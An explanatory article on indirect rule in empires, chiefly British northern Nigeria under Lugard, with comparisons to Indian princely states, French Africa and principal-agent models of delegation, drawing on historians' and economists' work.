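# Indirect rule: how empires governed through local chiefs, councils and religious leaders

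## What is indirect rule?

Indirect rule is government of a subject population through local leaders whom the ruling power recognises, supervises and can remove. The best-known example comes from northern Nigeria under the British. In the early 1920s a farmer there paid his tax to his village head, who passed it to a district headman. The district headman paid it into the treasury of the emir, the Muslim ruler of the area. In the wealthier and more organised emirates, the treasury kept half and sent the other half to the British colonial government. British officers had helped to work out what each village owed, but they did not collect the tax from the farmer themselves.

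Frederick Lugard (1926) described this chain in *The Dual Mandate in British Tropical Africa*. He had governed Nigeria and built much of the system, so his book is the fullest description of it and also a defence of it. Lugard noted that although the British set the general rate of the tax, the farmer would see it as his own ruler's tax. The emir and his officials drew their salaries from the emir's treasury, so the farmer would not think of them as government employees.

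The alternative is direct rule, in which the ruling power governs through its own officials and employs local people only as subordinates. The two can be hard to tell apart because every colonial government hired local people in large numbers. Lawrence (2016), in *Colonial Approaches to Governance in the Periphery*, a draft conference paper on French Algeria, points out that colonies under direct rule depended on local interpreters, clerks and tax collectors, some of whom had considerable influence. A clerk who ran an office during his superior's long absences might well have had more power than a minor village chief. The difference is that the colonial government recognized the chief as a ruler in his own right, while the clerk acted in a European's name.

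An intermediary is the local chief, king, council or religious head through whom the ruling power governs. A Resident was an imperial officer posted to a local ruler, who had to follow the Resident's "advice" on policy. Fisher (2008), in *Indirect Rule in the British Empire*, traces the office to India's princely states, the kingdoms that Indian rulers kept under British supremacy. The British first used Residents there in the mid-eighteenth century, and later administrators deliberately copied the arrangement elsewhere. In Nigeria, Lugard wanted the Resident to stay in the background. The emir had to follow the Resident's advice on general policy, but issued the resulting orders to his subordinates as his own.

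A protectorate is a territory whose ruler keeps his throne and, in law, some or all of his sovereignty, while a foreign power controls at least its defence and foreign relations. The term describes a legal status and doesn't reliably show how much the foreign power interfered. When France made Tunisia a protectorate in the 1880s, it left the bey in place and planned to have Tunisian courts for Tunisians and French courts for French citizens. According to Lawrence, who draws on the historian Mary Lewis, people claimed whichever nationality would get them into the court they preferred. Somebody had to rule on those claims, and French officials ended up with a large role in courts that Tunisians were supposed to run.

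### The scale from direct to indirect rule

In practice, indirect rule varies by degree. The most indirect form is the client state, which follows the empire in war and diplomacy but otherwise runs its own affairs. A large Indian princely state such as Mysore came fairly close to this. A supervised chief, such as a Nigerian emir, has less independence. He has his own court, treasury and subordinates, but an imperial officer watches all of them. Rule through local agents whom the empire appoints and can dismiss at will is close to direct rule. In southeastern Nigeria, for example, the British created "warrant chiefs", who held office through a British certificate and often had no earlier claim to rule anyone.

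Gerring and colleagues (2011), in *An Institutional Theory of Direct and Indirect Rule*, place direct and indirect rule on a single continuum. They imagine a dominant unit, A, and a weaker unit, B, and ask how much authority A delegates to B. The more A delegates, the more indirect the rule. Their scheme is deliberately broad, covering empires and their colonies, feudal kings and their principalities, and modern national governments and their regions.

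They also predict that the more centralised B already was, the more indirectly A will tend to rule it, other things being equal. A conqueror who takes over a working kingdom can use its existing tax collectors, judges and line of command. One who takes over a hundred self-governing villages finds nobody with authority over them all. But how indirectly a place is ruled also depends on the conqueror. *Continuity or Change?*, the African Economic History Network's summary of research on British and French colonies, reports that British rule was more indirect in regions with centralised institutions, as predicted, but that the French tended to rule such regions more directly. That fits the older view of the historian Michael Crowder (1964), who argued in *Indirect Rule* that the French and the British used chiefs in fundamentally different ways.

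The warrant chiefs expose a harder problem with the continuum. If indirect rule means sharing power with people who already have some, then a chief whom the British invented does not count, and Lawrence reports that Gerring and colleagues class such cases as pseudo-indirect rule. She reasonably asks why the British used these men instead of governing directly if they brought no authority of their own. The political scientist Mahmood Mamdani, who argues that indirect rule turned chiefs into local despots, would answer that colonial office itself made them powerful, whereas the first definition assumes they had power before they were appointed. Lawrence proposes to leave the chief's power out of the definition and to establish, case by case, how much he had and where he got it. This seems safer, since a definition that requires strong chiefs would assume an answer to what historians most want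 to find out.

In *Indirect Rule and Varieties of Governance*, Naseemullah and Staniland (2016) raise another objection to the simple split between direct and indirect rule, which is that it lumps together arrangements that differed in kind. Using British India as their case, they divide the arrangements between full independence and full direct rule into three types, mainly by whose law applied to ordinary people and who could use force against them.

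- **Suzerain rule.** The local ruler is nominally independent and free to order his internal affairs, but owes allegiance to the empire. His subjects live under his law and cannot appeal to the empire's. The princely states are the standard example.
- **Hybrid rule.** The state and local leaders share authority over the same people, under special laws that match neither local custom nor the ordinary colonial code. Both sides keep armed men. On the mountainous border with Afghanistan, British political agents acted as diplomats, administrators and soldiers all at once, and kept order together with tribal leaders.
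- **De jure rule.** On paper the state governs directly. In practice a landlord or strongman enforces order locally, and the signs of it are private armies, private jails and private control over tax collection.

Tax records give some idea of how much difference the last of these made. In the Madras Presidency, in the south, officials dealt directly with cultivators, while in the United Provinces, in the north, the state relied on landlords to collect from them. In 1910–11 the two raised nearly the same amount from similar areas of farmland, 64.9 million rupees in Madras and 67 million in the United Provinces. Officials took 1.8 million enforcement actions to recover unpaid revenue in Madras that year, against 216,000 in the United Provinces. Naseemullah and Staniland treat the gap as a measure of how much of the coercion the state itself carried out. Landlords presumably did a good deal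 of it too, which officials did not count.

They also point out that one colony could contain several types. Britain annexed Punjab in 1849 and governed its settled farming districts by a mixture of direct and de jure rule, while the tribal areas had hybrid rule. Both areas came under the same chief commissioner until 1901. Algeria was just as mixed, though scholars often treat it as the model of direct rule. Lawrence describes how French army officers there governed the countryside through Arab chiefs and kept Islamic courts, while civilian officials in the coastal towns applied French law. As late as 1875, more people lived in the military zones than in the civilian ones, about 1.4 million against a little over 1 million. Calling a whole colony or empire "direct" or "indirect" therefore hides much of this variation.

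Some cases do not fit neatly into the three types. Naseemullah and Staniland concede that the boundary between de jure and direct rule is blurred, and a landlord with a private jail fits poorly in a scheme of indirect rule because nobody has recognised him as a ruler. The scheme also fits Africa imperfectly. A northern Nigerian emir had judges who applied local law and custom, much as a prince under suzerain rule would, but British ordinances were also in force throughout his territory and his police carried no firearms. He falls somewhere between suzerain and hybrid rule.

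### Three tests for any system

A single scale is also a poor measure of a ruler who is strong in one respect and weak in another. He may control the courts but have no say over taxes, or hold wide powers but be subject to dismissal by a governor. Asking three separate questions about him is more informative.

**Who chooses and removes the local ruler?** In northern Nigeria, custom determined the candidate. In some emirates, two rival dynasties took turns. The British Governor then confirmed or refused the choice. He could also depose any ruler for misrule "or other adequate cause", and he decided what counted as adequate. Lugard advised officers to follow custom where they could, because an unpopular chief would struggle to assert himself and would be afraid to stop abuses in case he lost his few supporters. The Governor was therefore less free in practice than in law. A warrant chief, by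 contrast, owed his position to the certificate. On American reservations after 1934, the voters of a tribe could elect a council, but under a constitution that needed federal approval. A ruler has upward accountability where the power above can punish or remove him.

**Which powers does the empire reserve?** Lugard listed six powers that the British reserved in Nigeria. Emirs could not raise armed forces, impose taxes or legislate, although they could make local rules with the Governor's approval. The Governor also kept the right to take land for public and commercial purposes, to control foreigners and other outsiders, and to confirm and depose chiefs. An emir still appointed and dismissed his own subordinates, allotted land to his people, supervised the courts and spent his treasury's money under a budget that the British approved. Lugard claimed that the emirs accepted the restrictions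 as natural and, so far as he knew, never resented them. But he had imposed the restrictions himself, so emirs who resented them had good reason not to tell him.

A list of reserved powers can also make a ruler look freer than he was. Lord Hailey (1943), in *Indirect Rule in Theory and Practice*, surveyed Britain's tropical African colonies and found that most local treasuries needed a British district officer's countersignature to issue a cheque, even though the chiefs had their own budgets on paper. The district office kept the accounts of some of the weaker treasuries. The division of powers was clearer in the Indian princely states, at least formally. Britain controlled defence and foreign policy, and the princes had considerable autonomy in other matters.

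A ruler has downward accountability when people below him can punish or remove him, whether through elders, a council, an electorate or the threat of revolt. Indirect rule could weaken these checks even when no one intended it to. Hailey urged British officers to consult the council of elders along with the chief, but admitted that an officer in a hurry would be tempted to deal with the chief alone. He also saw that a chief could dodge blame by telling his people he was only "working under government orders". In Nigeria the effect was more deliberate. Lugard wrote that the government would support the emirs by force if necessary, and that intrigue against an emir was an offence a court could punish. He expected British officers to protect the peasants from extortion instead. Perhaps they often did, but complaining to a British officer meant appealing to the power above the emir, and gave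 peasants no power of their own over him.

How much power a local authority has does not determine whom it answers to. A hereditary prince may have wide powers that nobody beneath him can restrain, while an elected council may answer to its voters every few years but be able to do very little for them. Mamdani uses the term "decentralised despotism" for one combination, in which a chief holds all the powers of local government and answers only to the officials above him.

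### The main cases

The systems in the table below span roughly five centuries. The intermediaries ruled territories, except for the Ottoman religious heads, who had authority over members of their faith wherever in the empire they lived. The dates are approximate because empires set up and abandoned these arrangements at different times in different places.

| Case | Period | Type of intermediary |
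|---|---|---|
| Ottoman religious communities | 15th century to 1922 | Religious heads, such as patriarchs and chief rabbis |
| Indian princely states | Mid-18th century to 1947 | Hereditary princes |
| British Africa | About 1900 to the 1960s | Emirs, kings, chiefs and councils |
| French Africa | Late 19th century to about 1960 | Mostly appointed chiefs; monarchs in some protectorates |
| Belgian Africa | 1908 to 1962 | Recognised chiefs; in Rwanda, a king and mainly Tutsi chiefs |
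| United States reservations | 1934 onward | Elected tribal councils |

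## Why do conquerors rule through local people?

Conquerors have rarely had enough officials to govern a large population alone. In the late 1930s, the British, French and Belgian colonies in Africa had barely 3,000 European administrators for nearly 90 million people, according to *The Economic Legacies of the 'Thin White Line'* (Richens, 2009). That figure includes only officers who ran provinces and districts, not soldiers, doctors, engineers or headquarters staff. Nigeria's government employed about 2,000 Europeans in 1937, but only 353 of them were administrators of this kind. The historian Anthony Kirk-Greene, a former colonial officer in Nigeria, had used the phrase "thin white line" in 1980 for the small British service in Africa.

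| Colony, late 1930s | Administrators | Africans per administrator |
|---|---|---|
| Belgian Congo | 728 | 15,084 |
| Kenya | 164 | 18,697 |
| Gold Coast (now Ghana) | 91 | 39,219 |
| Nigeria | 353 | 56,428 |
| Rwanda | 25 | 67,108 |

These ratios are less exact than they look, since several colonies had never held a proper census. Richens also found mistakes in the figures that earlier historians used. For the Belgian Congo, many repeated a ratio of one administrator to 35,000 people, which left out 412 European "agents" who carried out censuses and public works. His own most extreme figure, one administrator to about 203,000 people in Niger, is uncertain because it assumes six officers, a number he estimated from Niger's share of French West Africa's administrators in 1921.

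Money was the main limit on the number of British officials. Each colony, rather than the British government, paid its field officers, according to *UK Government*, a National Archives blog post on how many officials ran the empire. London expected each colony to cover its own costs, so when export prices collapsed in the early 1930s, Nigeria cut its administrators from 431 in 1930 to 363 in 1935.

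Poverty only partly explains why colonies had so few officials. When Richens compared 32 colonies, revenue per head accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in how many administrators they had. The share rose to over 70 per cent once he added the number of European settlers, the number of Africans working for wages, and a rough measure of the profits that foreigners took out. Governments that wanted to take land for settlers or push people into wage labour seem to have found the officers to do it. Those that mainly wanted peace, taxes and export crops could leave more of the work to chiefs. The small number of officials was therefore partly a result of indirect rule as well as a reason for it.

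### Local knowledge and borrowed legitimacy

A local ruler also knew things that a foreign officer did not, such as who owned which field, who could afford to pay and who was likely to cause trouble. Officers could try to learn some of this, and a 1935 report on Nigeria, written for the government of Sierra Leone, described how they had to trace a people's history and institutions before reorganising its government. But they had to rely on local people, who often stood to gain from the answers they gave. An official in the Gold Coast complained that people knew little ancient tradition but had turned making new traditions into a "rural industry".

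Local rulers could also offer legitimacy, meaning that people accepted their right to give orders. A conqueror needs soldiers each time he compels obedience, so he spends much less when people already obey a chief out of habit, religion or respect for his family. Donald Cameron, as governor of Tanganyika, called Africans' loyalty to their own institutions "one of the most valuable possessions which we have inherited". Karen Fields, whose work on colonial Zambia and Malawi Richens draws on, called the chiefs' legitimacy "the best available makeshift" for a state with little money and no legitimacy of its own.

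Fields also argued that officials ruled indirectly whether or not they had a theory of it. Britain formally introduced indirect rule in Northern Rhodesia in 1929 and in Nyasaland in 1933, but in her view this changed little in practice. Officers had depended on chiefs even more in earlier years, when there were fewer officers. Richens notes that the French also needed the cooperation of African elites, so they tolerated slavery, and even slave trading, after conquering their part of West Africa.

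Local rulers also drew much of the anger that might otherwise have fallen on the colonial government. People who disliked a tax or a court ruling could blame the chief, and ambitious men could fight each other for his office. In 1930 an official in the Gold Coast reported that disturbances there were always "faction fights".

### Robinson's theory of collaboration

The British historian Ronald Robinson turned these observations into a general theory in his 1972 essay *Non-European Foundations of European Imperialism*. He argued that events in the conquered country mattered as much as the European causes that earlier historians had mostly emphasized, such as the search for markets or rivalry between governments. European power depended on bargains with local "collaborators", who gained trade, weapons, office or protection against rivals in return for their help. Collaborators also had to keep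 their own followers, so one who gave the Europeans too much could lose the influence that had made him useful.

According to Robinson, this explains why empires changed form as well as how they survived. Where local rulers kept trade open and debts paid, Europeans could often get what they wanted without annexing the country. If the bargain broke down, they might invade and then look for new partners to help them govern. They had to leave when they ran out of partners, either because nationalist movements had won those partners over or because cooperation had become too dangerous under nationalist pressure. *Informal Empire*, a study of the term for influence without annexation, likewise describes collaboration as what made both formal and informal empire work in Robinson's account.

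Robinson's theory differs from Kirk-Greene's explanation of how so few officers kept control. Kirk-Greene attributed it to coercion, collaborators, confidence and competence, but emphasized the last two, which are qualities of the officers themselves. Richens sides with Robinson, whose view is more plausible because even an able officer with 50,000 people in his charge could not have assessed every household's tax or heard every land dispute.

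The theory can explain too much, because any empire's survival can be put down to having enough collaborators and its fall to running out of them. To test the idea, a historian would have to show that local support fell away before imperial control did, and that other causes, such as war or bankruptcy in Europe, did not end that control. "Collaborator" is also a loaded word for people who often had little choice. A ruler who signed a treaty while an army stood outside his capital was bargaining only in a limited sense.

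### The delegation problem

Ruling through an intermediary can make financial sense. Suppose a conqueror can either send his own tax collectors into a province or have its existing ruler collect the taxes.

| Invented figures | Direct rule | Rule through an intermediary |
|---|---|---|
| Tax collected | 90 | 100 |
| Intermediary's share | 0 | 40 |
| Conqueror's own costs | 70 | 10 |
| Left for the conqueror | 20 | 50 |

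The intermediary collects more because he knows who can pay. He keeps 40, but the conqueror saves 60 on staff and soldiers and ends up 30 better off. This advantage depends on the cost of direct rule. If roads, telegraphs or a larger army cut that cost from 70 to 30, direct rule would leave the conqueror 60 instead of the 50 he gets through the intermediary, and he would do better to remove him.

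The knowledge that makes the intermediary useful also lets him cheat. Suppose he collects 100 but blames a bad harvest and reports only 80. If he still takes his agreed 40, he ends up with 60, and the conqueror is left with 30 after paying for supervision. The conqueror cannot easily tell whether the harvest was bad or the intermediary is lying. In this example, the intermediary could hide up to 30 before direct rule became the better choice for the conqueror. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose effort or honesty he cannot fully observe.

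In *The Political Economy of Indirect Control*, the economists Padró i Miquel and Yared (2012) built a mathematical model of such a relationship. The agent's task is to prevent "disturbances", such as riots, raids or tax evasion. The principal and the agent deal with each other repeatedly, and each round goes as follows.

1. The principal decides whether to intervene or to leave matters to the agent.
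2. If he leaves them to the agent, the agent secretly chooses high effort, which costs him something, or low effort, which costs him nothing.
3. A disturbance of some size follows. Large ones are more likely after low effort, but bad luck can cause one even when the agent has done his best. The principal sees the disturbance but not the effort.
4. If the principal intervenes instead, he controls disturbances himself and chooses how much force to use. Force beyond the minimum does nothing to reduce disturbances in that round. It only hurts the agent, and the principal has to pay for it.

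Both sides do better when the agent works hard than when the principal intervenes, but the principal would rather intervene than leave a lazy agent in charge. If they dealt with each other only once, the agent would have no reason to work, so the principal would take over with minimum force, which Padró i Miquel and Yared call direct control.

If the principal and agent deal with each other repeatedly, a better arrangement is possible, in which the agent works hard because a large disturbance may lead the principal to intervene and punish him. The principal must sometimes carry out this threat, because an agent who expected forgiveness would stop working. But since the agent does work hard while the two are cooperating, any large disturbance in those periods is bad luck, and the principal ends up punishing an agent who has done his job.

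The interventions are also temporary, because nobody can hold an emperor to a threat of permanent punishment. If the agent believed such a threat, it would frighten him more and make punishment rarer. But extra force is a burden on the emperor too, so he will use it only if he expects the agent to cooperate again afterwards. A harsher intervention is worthwhile only if cooperation resumes sooner.

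A principal can also punish an agent by dismissing him. In an extension of the model, Padró i Miquel and Yared find that the principal uses only replacement if replacing the agent is easy enough, and only intervention if it is too difficult. The difficulty depended on the kind of intermediary. The British could replace a warrant chief by giving someone else a certificate. It was harder to replace a ruler whose subjects thought that only his family could govern, unless a rival branch of the family was available.

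The principal can also pay the agent for keeping order, and the risk of losing that payment may eventually be enough to make the agent do so. Real agents have limited money, but the model implies that if they could pay unlimited amounts, fines would always be better than force, because the principal gains from a fine and loses from a military expedition.

Padró i Miquel and Yared use the early Roman Empire as one of their examples. Rome had no more than about 350,000 troops, so it left much of its frontier to client kings and tribes. Judea needed no Roman troops under King Herod, but later it needed as many as three legions. On the Rhine, Rome responded to Germanic raids with punitive expeditions and then resumed dealing with the tribes. In AD 9 Arminius, a nobleman of the Cherusci tribe with Roman citizenship, destroyed three legions. Rome retaliated with a brutal campaign from AD 14 to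 16, and then the emperor Tiberius recalled his general and returned to diplomacy. Rome later made Arminius's nephew king of the Cherusci.

The Roman case illustrates the pattern of harsh, temporary and repeated intervention, but it does not test the model, because Padró i Miquel and Yared chose it for its resemblance to the model. Rome had also invaded the land beyond the Rhine in 12 BC to conquer it, not to find agents there. The model treats the agent as a single player, although Padró i Miquel and Yared accept that he may stand for a whole society. This matters because the people killed in a punitive expedition are often not the ones who made the bargain.

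### India: annexing the princes and then keeping them

The British in India had more choice than most conquerors. By the 1840s the East India Company, the trading company that governed British India, had a large army and its own tax administration, and already ruled much of the country directly. It was able to take over many of the princely states, and for several years it did so.

The Company had first brought the princes under control through Residents and subsidiary alliances. In a subsidiary alliance, a prince agreed to pay for Company troops, usually stationed in his own territory, and to give up independent relations with other powers. The Nizam of Hyderabad signed one in 1798. The troops protected the prince from his enemies, but the Company could also use them against him. The Resident at his court reported on what he was doing, which reduced the prince's advantage in knowledge. In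 the model's terms, the arrangement made it cheaper for the Company to supervise the prince and to intervene.

Lord Dalhousie, governor-general from 1848 to 1856, preferred to annex states where he could find legal grounds. He believed British administration would be better for the inhabitants, and that the Company should use every just opportunity to consolidate its territory. Under the "doctrine of lapse", he refused to let adopted sons inherit certain dependent states whose rulers had died without a natural heir. The Company took Satara in this way in 1848, and Jhansi and Nagpur in 1854. In 1856 it annexed Awadh, a large and rich state in the north, arguing that its ruler governed badly. In effect, Dalhousie was counting on the Company to gain the princes' revenues without much larger costs.

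The rebellion of 1857 showed how dangerous annexation could be. It began as a mutiny in the Company's Bengal army, which had recruited many of its soldiers from Awadh. Landlords and peasants in Awadh joined the revolt, and the widowed queen of Jhansi became one of its best-known leaders. Most of the major princes stayed loyal to the British, and some sent troops to help them. But annexation alone cannot explain who rebelled. The soldiers had grievances about religion, pay and conditions of service, and Punjab, which had also been annexed recently, supplied many of the men who put the rebellion down.

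British leaders nevertheless concluded that the princes were worth keeping. When the Crown took over from the Company in 1858, Queen Victoria's proclamation renounced further expansion in India and promised to respect the princes' rights. Lord Canning, who had succeeded Dalhousie, compared the loyal states to breakwaters in a storm and gave their rulers written guarantees that Britain would recognise adopted heirs. Britain continued to intervene, however. It had taken over the government of Mysore in 1831 after a revolt, and did not return the state to the former ruler's adopted son until 1881. The princes remained until 1947, and economists have since compared their states with the annexed ones to measure the lasting effects of each kind of rule.

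### Why Britain kept more African rulers than France did

Britain and France were both short of officials in Africa, but they treated existing rulers differently. In 2020, the political scientist Carl Müller-Crepon measured the difference by using John Stewart's encyclopaedia of African rulers to trace the ruling lines of precolonial states through the colonial period. About seven in ten lines ended under French rule, twice the share under British rule.

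He gives three reasons. French governments had a more centralised and uniform plan of administration, a republican ideology of transforming the societies they ruled, and more administrators. Richens's figures support the last point, with about 25,000 Africans for each French administrator and 37,000 for each British one. But Richens found no clear difference between the empires after allowing for revenue, settlers and other local conditions, so France's larger staff may reflect the colonies it held more than a French style of government.

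The survival of a ruling line is also a limited measure of indirect rule. A king could lose his powers but stay on the throne. After a ruling family lost its throne, a chief could take its place and collect the same taxes, as often happened in French Africa. The two empires also conquered different states, some of which had resisted much harder than others.

Müller-Crepon's second comparison deals with some of this by looking within colonies. He concludes from it that Britain, unlike France, ruled centralised regions more indirectly than other regions. Local administrative records from eight British colonies show that centralised regions had larger districts, fewer administrators and bigger budgets for their chiefs' treasuries.

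Richens, by contrast, found that precolonial centralisation had no clear effect on the number of administrators. The two results are compatible, because he compared whole colonies and grouped the British, French and Belgian ones together. Colony-wide averages hide the differences that Müller-Crepon was looking for. Richens's own figures for Nigeria show one of them. In 1912 there were about 65,000 people per administrator in the northern emirates and 60,000 in the less centralised south. By 1938 the northern figure had hardly changed, while the southern one had fallen to about 45,000. The south was richer and could better afford administrators, but the government was already moving money from south to north and still did not increase the number of northern administrators relative to the population. Richens takes this as a sign that the emirs had more authority of their own than the southern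 chiefs.

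## How did the British system in northern Nigeria work?

Britain declared a protectorate over northern Nigeria in 1900 and put Lugard in charge, but the Sokoto Caliphate still ruled most of the region. Fulani scholars had founded this Muslim empire in the early nineteenth century, when they overthrew the Hausa kings in a jihad, or holy war. Emirs governed its provinces under the Sultan of Sokoto.

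Lugard took the outlying emirates first. After driving out the Emir of Kontagora in 1901, he invited the sultan to nominate a successor but received no answer. According to a history of Sokoto on webPulaaku, a website about the Fulani, the sultan could not accept without admitting that Britain had the right to depose an emir.

Johnston (1967), in *The Fulani Empire of Sokoto*, describes how Lugard prepared to attack Kano and Sokoto without telling the Colonial Office, which he feared would stop him. In October 1902 a Fulani official killed the British Resident at Keffi, and the Emir of Kano sheltered the killer, which gave Lugard a pretext. A new and more open-minded sultan took office within days, but Lugard did not wait to negotiate with him. A force of 40 British officers and NCOs and 800 African soldiers, with artillery and machine guns, took Kano in February 1903, and part of it took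 Sokoto on 15 March.

Lugard kept the emirates and looked for new emirs in the old ruling families. The Emir of Kano had fled, so Lugard installed a man the electors there had chosen. The Sultan of Sokoto had also fled, and Lugard replaced him with another member of the dynasty.

In 1906 rebels at Satiru, a village near Sokoto, destroyed a small British force and killed both political officers in the province. The only available troops were far away, yet the new sultan sent men against the rebels and most of the major emirs declared their loyalty to Britain. In *Native Administration in Nigeria*, the Oxford scholar Margery Perham (1937) argued that the emirs needed British support against their own subjects, and doubted that they had grown fond of their conquerors in three years. A 1902 letter that Johnston quotes supports her view. In it, a Fulani commander begged the sultan to keep quiet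 about plans to emigrate, because the people would throw off their allegiance if they found out.

### The emir and his officials

Lugard called the emir's whole government a "Native Administration". A British Resident ran each province, which might contain several emirates, and District Officers under him each supervised part of it.

A new emir took office in front of a large crowd and a parade of troops. He received a staff topped with a silver or brass crown, depending on his grade, and a scroll with the conditions of his appointment. He swore on the Koran to obey the Governor's lawful commands "provided that they are not contrary to my religion", and to report any conflict through the Resident. Lugard wanted the peasants to learn from the staff that the emir's power came from the British government. Yet he also wanted the emir's daily orders to appear to be the emir's own.

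Lugard reorganized the emirates below the level of the emir. The great men of an emirate had lived at court on income that their agents collected from villages scattered across the country. Lugard (1907), in *Memorandum on the Taxation of Natives in Northern Nigeria*, explained that he was grouping villages into compact districts and offering these men posts as district heads if they would live there. Each district head was responsible for tax and public order, and had to visit the capital at least twice a year so that the emir did not lose control of him. District heads were often men of the old ruling class, though those in Kano were reluctant to leave the city, and in Nupe the great men refused the posts and found other work.

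Lugard considered many titled courtiers useless but let them keep their posts. He made the emir support them out of a fixed income, expecting him to leave each post empty when its holder died.

The village head's main task was to divide his village's tax among its people. Perham describes how the British set the amount in the Muslim areas:

1. A British officer estimated the village's total income from its soil, livestock, crafts and distance from a market.
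2. He worked out the tax as a percentage of that income and announced the sum to the village head and council, with the district head present.
3. The village head divided it among the councillors, who represented hamlets or groups of families.
4. The councillors divided their shares among the heads of families, who decided what each member should pay.

A village head could use this process to overcharge the weak. As a safeguard, Lugard had each village head given a written statement of the village's tax in Hausa and Arabic, which villagers could demand to see. They could also complain to a touring British officer, although Perham thought this perhaps the least effective check. She put more trust in villagers knowing each other's affairs and being able to move away. The village head received a percentage of the tax, so he lost money when they left. She also admitted that officers often guessed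 a suitable tax per person, then worked backwards to the village's income.

The native courts handled most ordinary disputes and crimes. An *alkali*, or Muslim judge, applied Islamic law and local custom without lawyers, and could not order torture or mutilation. The Resident was supposed only to advise the emir, but he could overrule the emir's judges by ordering a retrial, changing the sentence or moving the case to his own court.

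The emir's police were unarmed, so if a whole community defied them, he had to ask the British to use force. The government did not station its own armed police in towns under an emir because Lugard thought they would weaken the emir's authority.

### How a British instruction reached a farmer

Suppose that a Resident wanted villagers to keep their wells clean.

1. He gave the emir his "advice", which was binding on general policy.
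2. If this required a new rule, the emir made one and sent it to the Governor for approval.
3. The emir then told his district heads, in his own name, to carry it out.
4. The district heads told the village heads, who told the farmers.
5. When a District Officer came to inspect the wells, one of the emir's messengers usually travelled with him and spoke for him.

A farmer who ignored the order would face the emir's police and an *alkali*. He might never receive instructions directly from a British officer, though he probably guessed that some of the emir's orders came from the British. Lugard expected farmers to know that the District Officer was watching for illegal taxes, so the arrangement depended on farmers seeing the emir as a real ruler who also had a superior.

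### The powers reserved to the Governor

Lugard meant the limits on the emirs to be permanent. He thought the reserved powers belonged to Britain as the trustee of the people's welfare, because it paid for the central government and defended the country.

| Reserved to the Governor | Left to the emir |
|---|---|
| Raising armed forces and allowing people to carry arms | Police without firearms |
| Imposing any tax | Assessing and collecting the authorised tax with British help; market dues and similar charges with special approval |
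| Making laws | Enforcing Islamic law and custom, unless inhumane or contrary to colonial law; local rules with approval |
| Taking land for public or commercial use | Allotting land to his own people and settling their disputes through the courts |
| Controlling Europeans and other outsiders | Governing African settlers who accepted his courts |
| Confirming and deposing rulers | Appointing his own subordinates |

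The emirs' most important loss was their armed force. Before the conquest, an emir could use his army to collect taxes, raid for slaves or fight a rival. Afterwards, he had no means of resisting the British if they turned against him.

Some of the powers in the right-hand column were weaker than they look. The Governor legally controlled all land in the north, so an emir who allotted land did so as the Governor's delegate. Emirs may not have been free to choose their subordinates either. Lugard wrote in 1907 that no emir could appoint anyone without the Resident's agreement, but he left this requirement out of *The Dual Mandate* in 1922. Perhaps the practice had loosened by then, or perhaps he took the requirement for granted.

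Europeans and other people outside the emir's jurisdiction lived in separate "townships" where possible. *The British in Northern Nigeria* (Heussler, 1968) describes the *sabon gari*, or "new town", which grew up outside cities such as Kano to house southern Nigerian clerks, drivers and shopkeepers.

### Where £100 of tax went

Lugard's memorandum, published in February 1907, set out how the British and the Native Administrations divided the tax. His percentages were approximate and varied with how much local government a place had. The amounts below show his percentages applied to £100 of tax. The split within Sokoto's share assumes the same proportions as in other emirates.

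| Area | Government | Emir | District heads | Village heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled emirate | £50 | £25–30 | £15–20 | About £5 |
| Sokoto | £25 | £37.50–45 | £22.50–30 | About £7.50 |
| "Unsettled" district with a headman | £75–80 | None | £15–20 | £5 |
| "Unsettled" district with village heads only | Up to £95 | None | None | £5 |

In a settled emirate, the emir paid his recognised officers of state probably about £5 in all out of his £25 to £30. He also had private estates, presents from lesser chiefs and, in some places, death duties and court fines. The emirs of Sokoto and Kano refused the fines because they believed that justice came from God and no man should profit from it. Sokoto kept three-quarters of its tax because its ruler was the religious head of the region's Muslims.

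The "unsettled" districts were those of non-Muslim peoples who had no paramount chief. These districts had few officials to pay, so the government took a larger share of the tax. That share often amounted to little, since many of these people paid less than a penny a year per adult. The general tax averaged about eight and a half pence across the taxed population.

Chiefs and headmen received a percentage of the tax, which gave them a reason to help the British find taxable wealth. Lugard noted that rulers who shared in the tax were "naturally ready to give all information". They also had a reason to collect more than they declared, so Lugard required written statements and allowed appeals. He reported that little or no extortion remained, but he had little way of knowing because much of the system was still incomplete.

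For the whole protectorate, including the separate tax on nomads' cattle, Lugard counted £67,017 in tax revenue for the government and £59,118 for the Native Administrations. The government's share fell far short of its costs. Even with few officials, the British had to pay for the troops who backed the emirs. According to Perham, the colonial army alone cost between £120,000 and £200,000 a year during the first decade, and by 1914 northern Nigeria had needed about £4 million in grants.

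In 1907 most of the Native Administration's half went to officials as personal income. By the time of *The Dual Mandate*, the native treasury paid them fixed salaries and spent any surplus on schools, roads, dispensaries and other public works. The north had fifty such treasuries, and by 1919 they had built up reserves of £486,654. The emir and the Resident drew up the budget together each year, and Lugard wanted the Governor or his deputy to approve it because otherwise the Resident might spend the money himself. The colony's auditors had no control over the accounts.

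### Lugard's defence of the system

Lugard thought Britain had two duties in Africa, which he called the "dual mandate". As a trustee it had to advance the welfare of Africans, and it also had to develop the continent's resources for the rest of the world. He openly said that Europeans had not come out of pure philanthropy, but he believed both sides could benefit.

He argued that rule through chiefs served the first duty because people would accept institutions that had grown out of their own traditions, and that changing too fast was more dangerous than changing too slowly. He added, more practically, that the emirs had every reason to report unrest, because rebels would attack them as well as the British. The chiefs were part of "a single Government" with the British officers, and had to earn their salaries by doing useful work.

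The Fulani were the weak point in Lugard's case for indirect rule. He conceded that if they were an alien race, then "we are denying self-government to the people over whom they rule". Many of the emirs were men he had accused of slave-raiding and tyranny before the conquest. He answered that the Fulani were more capable of ruling than the peoples under them, and closer to those peoples than a European could be. British officers would watch them constantly to prevent oppression, and would not restore their power over tribes that had won their independence.

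The first part of this answer was a racial ranking for which he gave little evidence. The historian Mervyn Hiskett questioned the word "alien" in a 1968 introduction to Temple's *Native Races and Their Rulers* (1918). He pointed out that the Fulani had lived among the Hausa for nearly three centuries before the jihad, and that the British knew very little about Fulani government when they took it over. Some officials considered restoring the Hausa dynasties that the Fulani had overthrown a century earlier. Temple, one of Lugard's senior officials, opposed this, and Hiskett thought it impossible. Lugard's difficulty remains whatever the emirs' ancestry, because their subjects had no more say over a familiar ruler than over a foreign one.

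### Critics and Perham's reply

Many educated Africans wanted elected representatives instead of government through chiefs. In 1920 delegates from Britain's four West African colonies met in Accra as the National Congress of British West Africa and asked for elected members in the colonial legislatures. Lugard answered such demands by arguing that a small educated class did not represent the masses, often could not speak their languages, and would clash with the chiefs. His argument was odd because the Fulani emirs he supported were also a small, unelected minority.

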